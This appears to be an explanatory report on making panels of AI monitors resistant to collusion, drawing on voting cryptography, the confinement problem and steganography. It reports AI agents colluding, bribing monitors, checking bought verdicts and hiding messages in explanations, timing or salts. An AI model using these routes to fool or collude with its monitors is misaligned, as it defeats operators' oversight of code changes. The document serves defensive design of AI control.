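The difference came from the grader's own solutions. For the interval task, the committed program that Gozel recorded was correct, so faulty programs no longer matched it. For the duration task, the grader's program accepted malformed text that it should have rejected, and solutions with the same fault scored well. In one run, the final solutions passed two-thirds of the hidden tests, the same share as the grader's program, but scored 0.99 in the evaluation. In the other run, they recovered to 96% of the hidden tests. With the ordinary grader, both runs had ended with fully correct solutions.

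The success on the interval task may have been partly luck. When Gozel separately asked the same grader to solve that task three times, it succeeded only once. A smaller model solved it all three times, and as an ordinary grader it let through only 4 faulty solutions out of 96. Neither model ever solved the duration task. Asking a grader to solve a few sample problems is therefore a useful check before relying on commit-first judging, and it cost Gozel about 15 pence for the larger model. Zhou found that the method helped larger graders on programming problems but harmed the smallest one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

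Gozel's experiment had only four tasks, and on two of them the model wrote correct programs from the start. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated graders, though anyone can rerun the hidden tests on the published solutions.

On a panel, commit-first judging has two further limits. Zhou's result assumes that the grader and the model it grades make largely independent errors. If all three graders are copies of the model that wrote the answer, all four may make the same mistake, and the wrong answer would then pass unanimously. The method also needs answers that software can compare. Two safe changes to a company's payment software can look completely different, so a code reviewer cannot judge a change by writing its own version and checking for a match.

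### The cost of freezing the evidence

An operator might want a grader to commit to its evidence as well as its verdict, so that an auditor can later see what the verdict was based on. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) found that this can make the verdicts worse. A model read a question and two answers and recorded the relevant evidence without choosing between them. The software then locked the record, and the model chose between the answers while seeing only that record.

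Singh compared this with three other procedures on 1,500 pairs of answers, using two graders and showing each pair in both orders, for a total of 24,000 judgments. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched human preferences.

| Procedure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Grader lists evidence but still sees the answers | 76.0% | 75.6% |
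| Grader sees only the frozen evidence | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Grader sees only frozen assessments of each answer, made separately | 67.3% | 69.2% |

Listing evidence made almost no difference while the grader could still see the answers. Freezing the evidence and removing the answers lowered performance by another 4.3 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6 for GPT-5. The graders also became less consistent. Under ordinary comparison, swapping the order of the answers changed 10.9% of Claude's verdicts and 8.3% of GPT-5's. With frozen evidence, it changed 18.9% and 15.9%, and Claude generated more than three times as much text per judgment.

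The likely reason is that the record leaves out details that the grader later needs and cannot recover. In a secondary analysis, Claude's explanations included the criterion that decided the human raters' choice in 73.4% of cases under ordinary comparison and 65.2% with frozen evidence. But the procedure adds a step, freezes the record and removes the answers at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these three changes. Human preferences are also an imperfect measure of which answer is better.

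Singh recommends keeping the record for audits but letting the grader see the original answers when it decides. Sealing a verdict needn't make the grader less accurate, because it can read everything and decide before it commits. Lost accuracy is a concern when an operator gives its monitors a frozen summary instead of the agent's work, for example to limit what the agent can communicate to them.

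### Graders that intend to collude

The studies of sealing cover biased graders, graders that copy or follow each other, and models that learn to exploit a grader. None of them includes graders that intend to collude, and no other published study appears to test sealed verdicts with such graders. In the closest experiments, models collude but their verdicts are not sealed.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* used committees in which some members had secret instructions to push a particular option. In one example, two of the four members colluded and voted for the agreed option, while the two honest members voted for the other. Sealing the votes would probably not have stopped the colluders, since they already knew which option to support.

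The experiment in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) is closer to a panel of graders. Two agents checked each other's work over many rounds. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the channel between them was too small to carry the log. The agents earned points for correct verdicts, and accepting usually earned more points than following the rule. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents accepted anyway.

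Once this had happened twice, Cahyono announced that the rewards had stopped. Depending on the model, both agents still accepted in 56%, 97% or 100% of the following rounds. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case. Replacing one agent with a newcomer after the rewards had stopped also ended joint acceptance, because the newcomer always refused, but the remaining agent kept accepting in 56% to 99% of its verdicts.

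If memory sustains collusion, sealing verdicts during each round may do little, because the agents still remember earlier rounds. An operator would also need to clear the graders' memories between cases. However, Cahyono studied a fairly mild form of collusion, in which the agents broke a rule they could not satisfy but did not knowingly approve bad work. When Cahyono enlarged the channel to fit the full logs, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

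A direct test of sealing would give graders a reason to approve work they know to be bad. It would then vary whether they can talk beforehand and whether they can see each other's verdicts.

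## Vote buying and verdicts that cannot be proved to a briber

An agent could bribe a monitor to approve work the monitor knows is bad, for example by promising it a favourable review later. But the agent needs to know how the monitor voted before it returns the favour. Vote buyers in elections also need to know how people voted, and the secret ballot makes that hard to find out.

Someone who buys a vote cast in a private booth cannot check how the seller voted. As Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) point out in *DAO Decentralization*, a rational seller would take the money and vote as they pleased. Suppose a monitor would lose 10 points in expected penalties by approving the bad change, and the agent offers a bribe worth 15. If the agent can check the verdict, it pays only for approval, so the monitor gains 5 points by approving and nothing by flagging. If the agent cannot check and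 pays anyway, the monitor gains 5 points by approving and 15 by flagging. A larger bribe raises both amounts equally, so flagging stays 10 points better, and an agent that understands this has no reason to pay.

Austgen and colleagues add that large-scale vote buying would be hard to organise and easy to trace. Those obstacles don't protect a panel of three monitors, because the agent needs at most three deals. Secrecy also doesn't stop a monitor that is inclined to pass the change without a bribe, like the models in the peer-preservation experiments.

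### Receipts and coercion

Early electronic voting protocols removed the voting booth's protection against vote buying. In *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, Benaloh and Tuinstra (1994) observed that all earlier verifiable protocols let voters keep a receipt that could prove how they voted. They found the same defect in more general protocols for computing a public result from a group's private inputs.

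A receipt-free protocol prevents voters from proving how they voted even if they want to, whereas ordinary ballot secrecy protects only voters who don't reveal their votes. Receipt-freeness has been hard to achieve. Hirt and Sako (2000), in *Efficient Receipt-Free Voting Based on Homomorphic Encryption*, showed that Benaloh and Tuinstra's own protocol for several authorities wasn't receipt-free, as had been claimed. Hirt and Sako's replacement needs secret one-way channels from the authorities to the voters.

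*Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) describes three demands that a coercer can make even when voters have no receipts. Each demand has a counterpart on a panel of monitors.

| Demand | In an election | On a panel |
|---|---|---|
| Vote at random | Cancels the voter's real choice with high probability | A monitor that would flag 90% of bad changes flags only half |
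| Abstain | Removes a vote for the other side | Removes a flag, unless the operator counts a missing verdict as one |
| Hand over the voting key | The coercer votes in the voter's place | The agent submits the monitor's verdict itself |

Even random voting helps the agent. If all three code reviewers flip coins, a bad change passes a unanimity rule 12.5% of the time instead of 0.1%.

*Coercion resistance*, the stronger property that covers these demands, means that a voter can appear to obey the coercer and still vote as they wish. Juels and colleagues define it with a game. A coin flip decides whether the targeted voter obeys and hands over the real key, or resists by handing over a fake key and secretly voting with the real one. The coercer can use the key they receive, sees the public record and the result, and guesses whether the voter obeyed. The scheme is coercion-resistant if the coercer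 guesses essentially no better than someone who sees only the final count.

Coercion resistance implies receipt-freeness. *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009) defines receipt-freeness as coercion resistance against a coercer who cannot send the voter any messages, so the implication follows almost immediately. Which property a panel of monitors needs depends on what the operator can block. If the agent can only read what a monitor sends it, receipt-freeness is enough. But monitors have to read the agent's code, so the agent can always send them instructions through it.

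### Fake credentials

Juels and colleagues achieve coercion resistance by letting voters lie about their keys. The procedure works as follows:

1. A registrar privately gives each voter a random secret string, the *credential*. It publishes an encrypted copy next to the voter's name.
2. To vote, the voter encrypts both a choice and the credential, and posts them anonymously. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of a statement, shows that the choice is one of the permitted options.
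3. A voter under pressure gives the coercer a different random string and says that it is the credential. The coercer can vote with it, and the ballot looks like any other.
4. The voter later votes with the real credential.
5. The counting authorities remove duplicate ballots that use the same credential. They then shuffle and re-encrypt the rest, so that nobody can trace a ballot back to its posting.
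6. They compare each encrypted credential with the shuffled list of registered ones. The test reveals only whether two encrypted strings match. They discard ballots without a match and decrypt the votes on the others.

The coercer learns how many ballots had bad credentials, but not whose they were. This hides a voter only if some of those ballots come from other people, and the authorities can add some themselves.

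The scheme assumes that the coercer does not interfere with registration, control a majority of the counting authorities or watch the voter continuously. The voter also needs an anonymous channel, because a coercer who can see who voted can force people to abstain. The computation needed for counting grows with the square of the number of ballots, which *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) lists as an obstacle to large elections. A newer system called Athena reduces this to linear growth, though the difference would hardly matter for a panel of three. *Secrecy and Verifiability* also notes that the original definition of coercion resistance seems to need a patch before any scheme can satisfy it.

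Juels and colleagues exclude write-in votes, because a coercer could tell a voter to write in a particular random string and then look for it in the published results. Monitors often produce the equivalent of write-ins, since a published explanation can contain any agreed phrase, and even a score with several decimal places could carry an identifying mark. An operator that wants receipt-free verdicts should therefore keep the explanations private and show other models only "approve" or "flag", if it shows them individual verdicts at all.

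### How commit-reveal creates a receipt

Ordinary commit-reveal gives every monitor a receipt for its verdict. A monitor that can reach the agent before the deadline can send it the verdict and the salt, which the agent can check against the published hash to confirm how the monitor voted. This proof is convincing because the binding commitment prevents the monitor from changing its verdict later.

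Hiding doesn't prevent this, because it only protects a monitor that keeps its salt secret. More elaborate seals have the same limit. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) describes a system that lets voters delegate their votes and encrypts their choices until a set time. The paper proves that, before then, no efficient attacker can tell which of two known choices an honest voter submitted. The theorem does not cover a voter who helps the attacker, or anything after the seal opens.

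After the reveal, the agent can use the published openings to check every verdict it bought, without any message from the monitor. Colluding monitors can check on each other in the same way.

If the operator draws the salts and keeps the openings private, a monitor has no opening to show a briber. Having the operator draw the salts also stops monitors from hiding messages in them. Cryptographers have developed several other fixes, which suit panels of rival developers and vote counts that an outside auditor has to check.

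### Taking the proof away

The secret exponent that lets someone open a Pedersen commitment to any value is an example of a *trapdoor*. If *h* = *g*ᵗ, the trapdoor is *t*, and the commitment *C* = *g*ʳ*h*ˣ equals

*C* = *g*ʳ⁺ᵗˣ,

and any pair of *x* and *r* with the same total *r* + *tx* opens it. Let *x* = 1 mean "approve" and *x* = 0 mean "flag". With *t* = 5, a monitor that sealed a 1 using *r* = 7 has a total of 12, so it can also open the commitment as a 0 using *r* = 12. (Real values are far larger.) If the monitor knows *t*, it can show the agent a valid opening for "approve" whatever it sealed, and the opening stops being proof.

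The monitor could also use the trapdoor to change its vote after seeing the others. To prevent this, the operator can collect the true opening through a private channel when the monitor seals its vote, and ignore any later one. But an auditor who wasn't present has to trust the operator's record. *A Protocol for Cast-as-Intended Verifiability with a Second Device* (2023) describes a similar problem in a voting scheme whose registrar generates a trapdoor for each voter. The trapdoors make the proofs deniable, but voters have to trust the registrar not to misuse them.

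An authority can instead *re-randomise* an encrypted verdict. In the ElGamal cryptosystem, a verdict *m* encrypted under the public key *y* is the pair (*g*ʳ, *my*ʳ). The authority picks its own random number *s* and multiplies the two parts by *g*ˢ and *y*ˢ:

(*g*ʳ, *my*ʳ) → (*g*ʳ⁺ˢ, *my*ʳ⁺ˢ)

The new pair contains the same verdict, but the monitor doesn't know *r* + *s*, so it cannot use that sum to prove what the pair contains. The authority can make the new pair without being able to read the verdict, but it must do so before publishing anything. Juels and colleagues point out that a coercer can otherwise give a voter a ready-made encrypted vote and check that the same string appears on the public record.

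The authority could also swap the verdict for a different one, so the monitor needs evidence that this didn't happen. An ordinary proof would give the monitor another receipt, so the authority can instead use a *designated-verifier proof*, which convinces only the monitor. For example, the authority can prove the statement "either I re-randomised this verdict correctly, or I know the monitor's secret key". The monitor knows that nobody else has its key, so it believes the first half. The agent has no reason to believe it, because the monitor knows its own key and could have produced the same proof for a false claim.

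Juels and colleagues describe a voting scheme by Magkos and others that relied on an interactive proof meant to convince only the voter. But if a coercer chose the voter's random questions in advance, the answers became evidence for the coercer too.

Another repair is to let voters secretly replace a vote that a coercer has seen. *VoteAgain* (2020) explains that the authorities must then discard the replaced votes without revealing which ones. In DeVoS, a trusted party re-encrypts the old ballot of anyone who doesn't vote in a given round, so a new ballot looks the same as an unchanged one. But a willing voter can still sell a vote under DeVoS, according to *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026). An operator worried about bribes therefore needs more than secret replacement, which helps voters who want to escape a coercer.

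Replacement also fails if the coercer acts last. Loki, a voting protocol from 2024, was meant to solve this with a server that recognises coerced ballots. Each ballot includes an encrypted list of which earlier ballots the voter cast freely, and a voter under pressure gives the coercer a false list. The server then ignores the coerced ballot and posts extra ones so that nobody can tell what it ignored. Qiao and colleagues found that a coercer could guess the true list, since a record of three ballots, for example, has at most eight possible lists.

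They then proved more generally that, for a broad class of protocols including all the well-known ones, nothing can prevent last-minute coercion unless the voter and the authorities agreed on a secret beforehand. Roughly, a coercer who knows all the voter's secrets can do whatever the voter can do, and the server cannot tell them apart.

Panels of AI monitors may have very few secrets. An agent that is a copy of a monitor and knows its instructions can imitate everything the monitor would write. The operator would need to give each monitor a private credential, or accept verdicts only over a connection that the agent cannot use. Monitors must also stop being able to replace their verdicts before anyone can see another verdict, or a monitor could copy the majority.

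### Outcomes as receipts

Even if votes are perfectly secret, the agent can sometimes infer them from the outcome. If the company requires unanimous approval and the change goes live, the agent knows that all three monitors approved. Cryptography cannot hide this, and Juels and colleagues allow for it by comparing their coercer with one who sees the final count. They note that a coercer who knows every other voter is a Republican will recognise the one Democratic vote.

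Now suppose that two approvals out of three are enough and that, as far as the agent knows, each monitor approves with probability 50%. The eight possible combinations of verdicts are equally likely, and four of them pass the change. A given monitor approved in three of those four, so if the change passes, the agent's estimate of the probability that this monitor approved rises from 50% to 75%.

An honest monitor may be equally likely to approve or flag a borderline change, but it nearly always flags a bad one. Suppose the agent has bribed one of three monitors to approve a bad change and thinks the monitor is equally likely to keep or break its promise. The other two each miss a bad change 10% of the time, independently. Under majority rule, the change passes with probability 19% if the bribed monitor approves it and 1% if the monitor flags it. If the change passes, the agent can therefore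 be 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.01) = 95% confident that the monitor kept its promise.

| Rule and situation | Probability that the monitor approved, if the change passes | If the operator blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, even odds for all | 100% | 43% |
| Majority, even odds for all | 75% | 25% |
| Unanimity, bad change, two honest partners | 100% | 49.7% |
| Majority, bad change, two honest partners | 95% | 45% |

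If the bad change passes, the outcome is good evidence that the bribed monitor approved it as promised. If the operator blocks the change, the agent learns hardly anything about how that monitor voted, because the monitor can say that it approved and that another monitor raised the flag. The agent therefore cannot reliably punish a monitor for breaking a promise. But it can offer to pay only if the change passes, and a bribe that depends on the majority result needs no proof of any individual vote.

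Publishing the vote count leaks more about individual verdicts than publishing only the panel's decision, since a count of 3–0 reveals every verdict even under majority rule. A larger panel reduces the leak. Under majority rule with nine monitors, each equally likely to approve or reject, the panel's approval raises the probability that a given monitor voted to approve from 50% to only 64%.

The operator can also delay the outcome. A bribe then takes longer to settle, and if the operator erases the monitor's memory before then, as Cahyono did with both agents, the monitor may no longer be there in any useful sense to collect the reward. But the company can't hide forever whether it deployed the change, and delaying an urgent security fix leaves the vulnerability open longer. Delay also doesn't change a disposition that training put into the monitor's weights.

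In theory, random panels protect better. Suppose the company draws three monitors from a pool of 30 for each change and requires unanimity. If an agent has bribed three of the 30, the chance that the panel consists of those three is 1 in 4,060. If it has bribed half the pool, the chance of a fully bribed panel is 11%, and it must bribe 25 monitors to have a better than even chance. An approval also reveals less about any one monitor if the agent doesn't know who sat on the panel. This protection assumes that the agent must bribe each monitor separately. If the pool consists of 30 copies of one model, an offer that persuades one copy may persuade them all.

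Random overrides add noise to the outcome itself. The operator can safely send some approved changes to an engineer anyway, which gives a monitor another excuse when a change doesn't go live. But this doesn't hide what a successful approval reveals. To hide that, the operator would have to let some flagged changes through. If it passed 1% of them at random under a unanimity rule, the 100% in the third row of the table would fall to 67%, but the share of bad changes that get past three honest monitors would rise from 0.1% to 1.1%. That is a large increase in risk for giving a briber some doubt. Juels and colleagues suggest adding blank and invalid ballots to an election, which creates uncertainty without changing who wins, but there is no similarly harmless way to add noise to a verdict that blocks or passes a change.

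### Hardware and borrowed keys

Fake credentials work only if voters control their real ones. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that runs a program whose data the computer's owner cannot read or alter. It can also prove to outsiders which program it is running. If a voter's key exists only inside such a program, the program can restrict how the voter uses it, which is called *key encumbrance*. A buyer then no longer has to trust the seller, because the program can enforce the sale and pay if and only if the seller votes as agreed.

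Austgen and colleagues built a prototype to show that this is feasible. It targeted *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), online groups whose members vote on a blockchain about matters such as how to spend the group's funds. The team considered such schemes a realistic future threat but not a current one in 2023, since a few large holders dominated most DAO votes anyway. *Liquefaction* (2024) concludes that existing definitions of coercion resistance don't consider encumbered keys, and that this kind of vote buying effectively breaks all of them. Austgen and colleagues discuss countermeasures, and *Liquefaction* mentions one called *complete knowledge*, a proof that someone knows a key and can use it without any such restriction.

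Whoever runs a language model, rather than the model itself, normally holds the key, so the risk depends on who that is. A company that hosts all three code reviewers can keep the keys in its own software. If outside vendors host them, a vendor could prove to a third party what its monitor returned, and hardware that proves which model ran would make that evidence stronger. A regulator might want such evidence from the company, but it would be equally useful to a briber. The operator can reduce this conflict by sending the proofs only to the regulator, preferably in a form that convinces nobody else.

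Even without special hardware, an agent can use a copy of the monitor as a rough receipt. If the agent has the same model and knows the monitor's exact input, it can run the copy to predict the verdict. Private instructions and some randomness make this prediction less certain, but not by much when the model would approve a change under almost any instructions.

### Anonymous judges in figure skating

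After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union (ISU) stopped publishing which figure skating judge had given which score. This was meant to make judges harder to pressure, since their national federations could no longer look up their scores.

The economist Eric Zitzewitz compared results from before and after the reform. He could no longer see how individual judges scored their compatriots, so he measured whether skaters did better when a judge from their own country sat on the panel. A judge can create this advantage both by favouring a compatriot directly and by trading votes with other judges. If anonymity had broken up the trades, the advantage should have shrunk, but it grew slightly.

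The ISU also replaced the scoring system, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of anonymity. Vote trading may have fallen while open favouritism rose, or neither may have changed much. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that hiding names is enough.

The published sheets may also have given judges a receipt they could use to prove their scores to a briber. The ISU still listed each judge's scores, but without names. Under the new system, judges graded every jump, spin and step sequence from −3 to +3. Ten grades allow 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, combinations, so a judge could in principle have identified their own row by describing it in advance. This is the same problem as with write-in votes, and publishing only the combined score would have avoided it.

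Anonymity also prevented outsiders from checking individual judges. The ISU restored the judges' names from the 2016–17 season, and *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* (BuzzFeed News, 2018) used them to compare each judge's scores with the average of the other judges on the panel, across more than 1,600 performances. Judges gave skaters from their own country 3.4 points more on average, when totals ranged from the 40s to above 220. Of more than 200 judges, 27 favoured their compatriots so consistently that chance would produce such a pattern less than once in 100,000 times. Sixteen of the 27 were among the 48 judges chosen for the 2018 Olympics.

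Dumoulin and Mercier report in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges* that the ISU later suspended two Chinese judges suspected of favouring Chinese skaters at those Olympics.

An operator that sees every verdict can avoid some of this drawback by hiding the verdicts from the agent and the other monitors while keeping a full record for itself. It can then check whether one monitor is unusually lenient towards one agent. The ISU's experience suggests that having the record isn't enough. BuzzFeed News recreated the algorithm that the ISU used to find suspicious scores and found that it would have flagged barely 1% of technical scores. The algorithm checked one performance at a time, so it could not detect a judge who gave compatriots slightly higher scores year after year. The ISU has since shown interest in better tools, and says that a company called Maelstrom presented a data-driven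 analysis of judging at the ISU's 2026 congress.

If most monitors collude, an operator that measures each one against the panel average could also end up replacing an honest monitor. One judge told BuzzFeed News that five or six members of a panel sometimes agreed on their scores beforehand, which made an honest judge look biased. To avoid this, the operator needs some cases where it knows the right verdict independently, such as changes that engineers have examined closely.

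The operator's record also doesn't help anyone who distrusts the operator. A company under pressure to ship might prefer lenient monitors, much as the national federations that choose skating judges prefer ones who favour their skaters. An outside auditor could detect this only with access to individual verdicts, and would have to keep those verdicts secret from the agents and monitors for as long as a bribe could depend on them.

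## Restricting channels, and what still gets through

Keeping verdicts secret achieves little if the monitors can exchange information some other way. Isolation is the attempt to close those other channels, a problem computer scientists were working on decades before AI monitors existed.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can let someone else's program process confidential data without the data leaking to the program's owner. Lampson listed several ways it could leak. The program could store the data until its owner collected it, write it to a file, or send it in a message. It could also encode the data in the amount of its bill, which the owner has to see, or vary how heavily it used the computer so that another program could detect the machine slowing down.

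Files and memory are *storage* channels. The bill is a *legitimate channel*, which has to exist but can carry more than it should. The slowdown is a *covert channel*, which carries information although nobody meant it to. On a panel, the operator corresponds to the customer and a monitor to the program. The owner corresponds to the monitor's intended recipient, such as another monitor or the agent. Shared notes are storage channels, verdicts and explanations are legitimate channels, and a monitor's response time is a covert channel.

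Lampson's strictest remedy is total isolation, in which the program keeps no memory between jobs and calls no other program. This is impractical because even reading a file requires calling the operating system. Another rule, *masking*, lets the customer decide everything the program puts into its remaining channels. For example, the customer works out the bill, and the program's owner can refuse the job if the amount is wrong, as with a purchase order.

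An operator can mask a monitor's timing by releasing every verdict at a fixed moment, but not the verdict itself, because an operator that could work out the right verdict wouldn't need the monitor. The operator can still limit the channel's *capacity*, the amount of information it can carry. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could leak only "a few bits or tens of bits".

Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and recent experience supports this. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned channel within one week in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that such communication often began when one agent left a note or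 file in an outside system and others noticed it. These agents were not monitors, but OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

### The prisoners' problem

In the *prisoners' problem*, which Gustavus Simmons introduced in 1983, two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters and will put them in solitary confinement at the first sign of a code. They need *steganography*, which hides a message inside an innocent-looking one so that nobody notices it. According to *On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), the prisoners' problem was a ruse to interest academics in a classified problem about arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A treaty might allow a sensor to report the number of missiles but not their location, so each country had to make sure that the other's sensors weren't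 secretly sending more.

The sensors' reports also needed authentication, extra bits that prove a report is genuine. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons recalls showing that a sender can give up some of these bits to make room for a hidden message. With 64 authentication bits, for example, a sender could hide 20 bits and keep 44 for authentication. The visible report stays the same, and discovering the hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher. A sender can similarly hide a message in the random salt of a commitment.

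On a panel, the operator is the warden. The operator can be a passive warden, which only reads what the monitors write, or an active one, which also changes it.

### When a hidden message is undetectable

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the passive warden's task as a statistical test. Let *P*(*m*) be the probability that an honest sender writes the message *m*, and *Q*(*m*) the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. The *relative entropy* measures how far apart the two distributions are:

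*D* = Σ *P*(*m*) log₂ [*P*(*m*)/*Q*(*m*)]

If *D* is zero, the two senders are equally likely to write any given message, so the warden can't tell them apart by reading their messages. If *D* is at most ε and the warden never accuses an honest sender, it misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε). With ε = 0.1, it misses at least 93% of hidden messages.

Imperfectly hidden messages become easier to detect as they accumulate. For 100 independent messages, each with ε = 0.1, the bound falls to 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. An operator that keeps thousands of verdicts from the same monitor may therefore find a pattern that no single case would reveal. More data doesn't help if the hiding is perfect (ε = 0).

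Cachin warns that such results depend on how well the model fits real messages. For example, encrypted text is perfectly hidden among random bits, but no warden would let prisoners send each other random bits. An operator also has to know how an honest monitor writes. If the operator's only examples come from a monitor that has colluded since its first day, the test has no honest writing to use for comparison.

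Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), consider a warden with limited computing power. They prove that two parties can exchange hidden messages that no such warden can detect noticeably better than by guessing, if four conditions hold:

- The permitted messages are random enough. Whatever came before, the most likely next block of the message has a probability below 1/2. (In technical terms, its *min-entropy* is above 1 bit.)
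- The sender and receiver share a secret key.
- *One-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography already assumes this.
- The sender can draw as many independent samples as it needs from the distribution of innocent messages.

Hopper and colleagues call the sampling condition the weakest point of their schemes, because a human writer may be unable to produce independent samples. Language models may meet this condition more easily, since they generate text by sampling. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) concludes from later work that sufficiently capable models can create practically undetectable covert channels, even without a shared key if the messages are random enough. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that some assumption about the innocent messages is still unavoidable.

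A single verdict usually fails the randomness condition. If a monitor flags 90% of bad changes, the probability of its most likely verdict on a bad change is 0.9, which is above 1/2. But the most likely sequence of seven such verdicts has a probability of only 0.9⁷, or 48%, so a block of seven meets the condition if the monitor's errors look random to the operator. Restricting monitors to "approve" and "flag" therefore slows hidden communication but doesn't make it detectable.

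An active warden, who can alter messages, has a stronger position. Hopper and colleagues note that replacing every message with a fresh innocent one destroys whatever it contained. An operator can do this to the wording of a monitor's explanation but not to its verdict, since replacing the verdict with one from another source makes the monitor pointless.

### How much a verdict can carry

A message that can take *n* different values carries at most log₂ *n* bits. The table gives this limit for several kinds of output that one monitor might see from another.

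| Visible output | Possible values | Bits per case | Bits over 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve or flag | 2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Approve, flag or no answer | 3 | 1.6 | 1,585 |
| Whole-number score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 | 3,459 |
| Whole-number score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 | 6,658 |
| Explanation of 200 tokens | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 3,322 | 3.3 million |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each a word or part of a word. The real capacity of an explanation is far lower, because most sequences of tokens are nonsense. But a monitor that could choose between two equally natural wordings once every ten tokens could still hide 20 bits in 200 tokens, three times as much as in a score from 0 to 100. Identifying one agent out of 1,000 takes only 10 bits.

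Colluders that want to look normal can also send less through their verdicts than the table suggests. Suppose an honest monitor flags 2% of changes. A colluder that keeps to this rate can convey at most 0.14 bits per verdict on average, or about 141 bits over 1,000 cases. To reach that limit, it would have to choose its verdicts without regard to the code under review, which would make it a conspicuously bad monitor.

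A monitor's response time can carry more information than its verdict. If a monitor may take up to a minute and others can tell to the second when it answered, the delay has 60 possible values and carries up to 5.9 bits. Adding the one-bit verdict brings the total to as much as 6.9 bits, slightly more than a score from 0 to 100 carries.

### Isolating a panel and what it costs

A channel works only if another monitor can read it, so the simplest and most effective rule is that no monitor sees another's output. Shu's experiment suggests that this rule reduces accuracy only slightly. The operator also has to hide the outcome of each change. If changes need unanimous approval, a monitor that approved a change and then learns it was blocked can infer that another monitor flagged it. But hiding outcomes prevents monitors from learning from their mistakes, so engineers have to study those mistakes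 and update the monitors' instructions themselves.

Monitors should share no files or memory, and each should start every case afresh. This makes some attacks harder to catch, because an agent can spread an attack over ten changes that each look harmless on their own. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* cites work by Makins and colleagues (2026) in which attacks split across several model instances got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together. The operator can reduce this problem by attaching the relevant earlier code changes to each case. It should leave out monitors' notes on those changes, because the notes would act as shared memory.

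With a fixed format, a monitor picks from a short list and the operator's software writes the message. An engineer who receives only "flag" then has to find the bug again. A list of 16 standard reasons would help and would add at most 4 bits. The operator can also show the full explanation only to the engineer, so that a message hidden in it doesn't reach the AI it was meant for. However, the agent usually has to fix the code, so it needs to know what was wrong, and any useful explanation it receives could also carry a hidden message.

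Fixed timing requires the software to hold all verdicts until the deadline. If most reviews take five seconds and the deadline is a minute, most changes wait an extra 55 seconds. Many changes can wait at once, so the panel still handles as many per day, but urgent fixes take longer. The software should treat a missing answer as a flag, as it would a missing opening. That removes the third possible value from the table and brings the capacity back to 1 bit.

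If an explanation has to go to another model, the operator can have it rewritten first. Wartime censors did this with telegrams. Anderson and Petitcolas recount that one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, cites a 2023 study by Roger and Greenblatt in which rewriting limited the schemes they had built for hiding messages to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A 200-token explanation is somewhat shorter than a kilobyte. But in a 2025 study by Mathew and colleagues, one-bit messages optimised against rewriting still got through more than 90% of the time.

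Rewriting can only remove hidden messages that depend on the wording. If a code change has two bugs and a monitor mentions one of them, the choice of bug can still carry a hidden message, because any rewriting that keeps the meaning keeps that choice. Rewriting can also damage the explanation. In one set of 160 short remarks about a market, Denamganaï's automatic check found that 151 kept their meaning after rewriting, so about 6% didn't. Code review leaves a rewriter less freedom because it needs exact function names and line numbers. The rewriting model must also be one that the monitors cannot recruit. Some cryptographic protocols avoid these compromises by leaving no room for hidden messages, but they need messages with a strict mathematical form.

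### When one bit is enough

Suppose the operator follows all these rules and can prove that at most one bit per case reaches a monitor from outside. Schroeder de Witt argues that such a limit on information does not necessarily limit the harm.

In Lampson's example, a program without goals that leaks one bit of a customer's record will leak an arbitrary and probably useless one. A *strategic* program, which chooses its actions with their consequences in mind, can use the bit to answer the most damaging yes-or-no question about the customer, such as whether she is about to default on a loan. The program's owner has to know which question the bit answers, but if the question is obvious to both, only the answer has to pass through the channel. Game theorists had a version of this idea by 1974, when Robert Aumann showed how a small signal can select one of many joint plans.

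Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is ordinary data compression, with shared knowledge as the codebook. Lampson's limit already allows for any code, but Schroeder de Witt thinks the problem is that colluders choose what to compress by how much damage it does, so a small leak can contain the most harmful data.

A limit on leaked information does limit harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

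1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The parties lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is smaller than the *entropy* of the most harmful fact, meaning the average amount of information needed to convey it.

An agent may want to tell a monitor only "approve this one". The first condition holds for monitors that merely share a blind spot, since they don't choose which bugs to miss, but an operator worried about collusion cannot assume that it holds.

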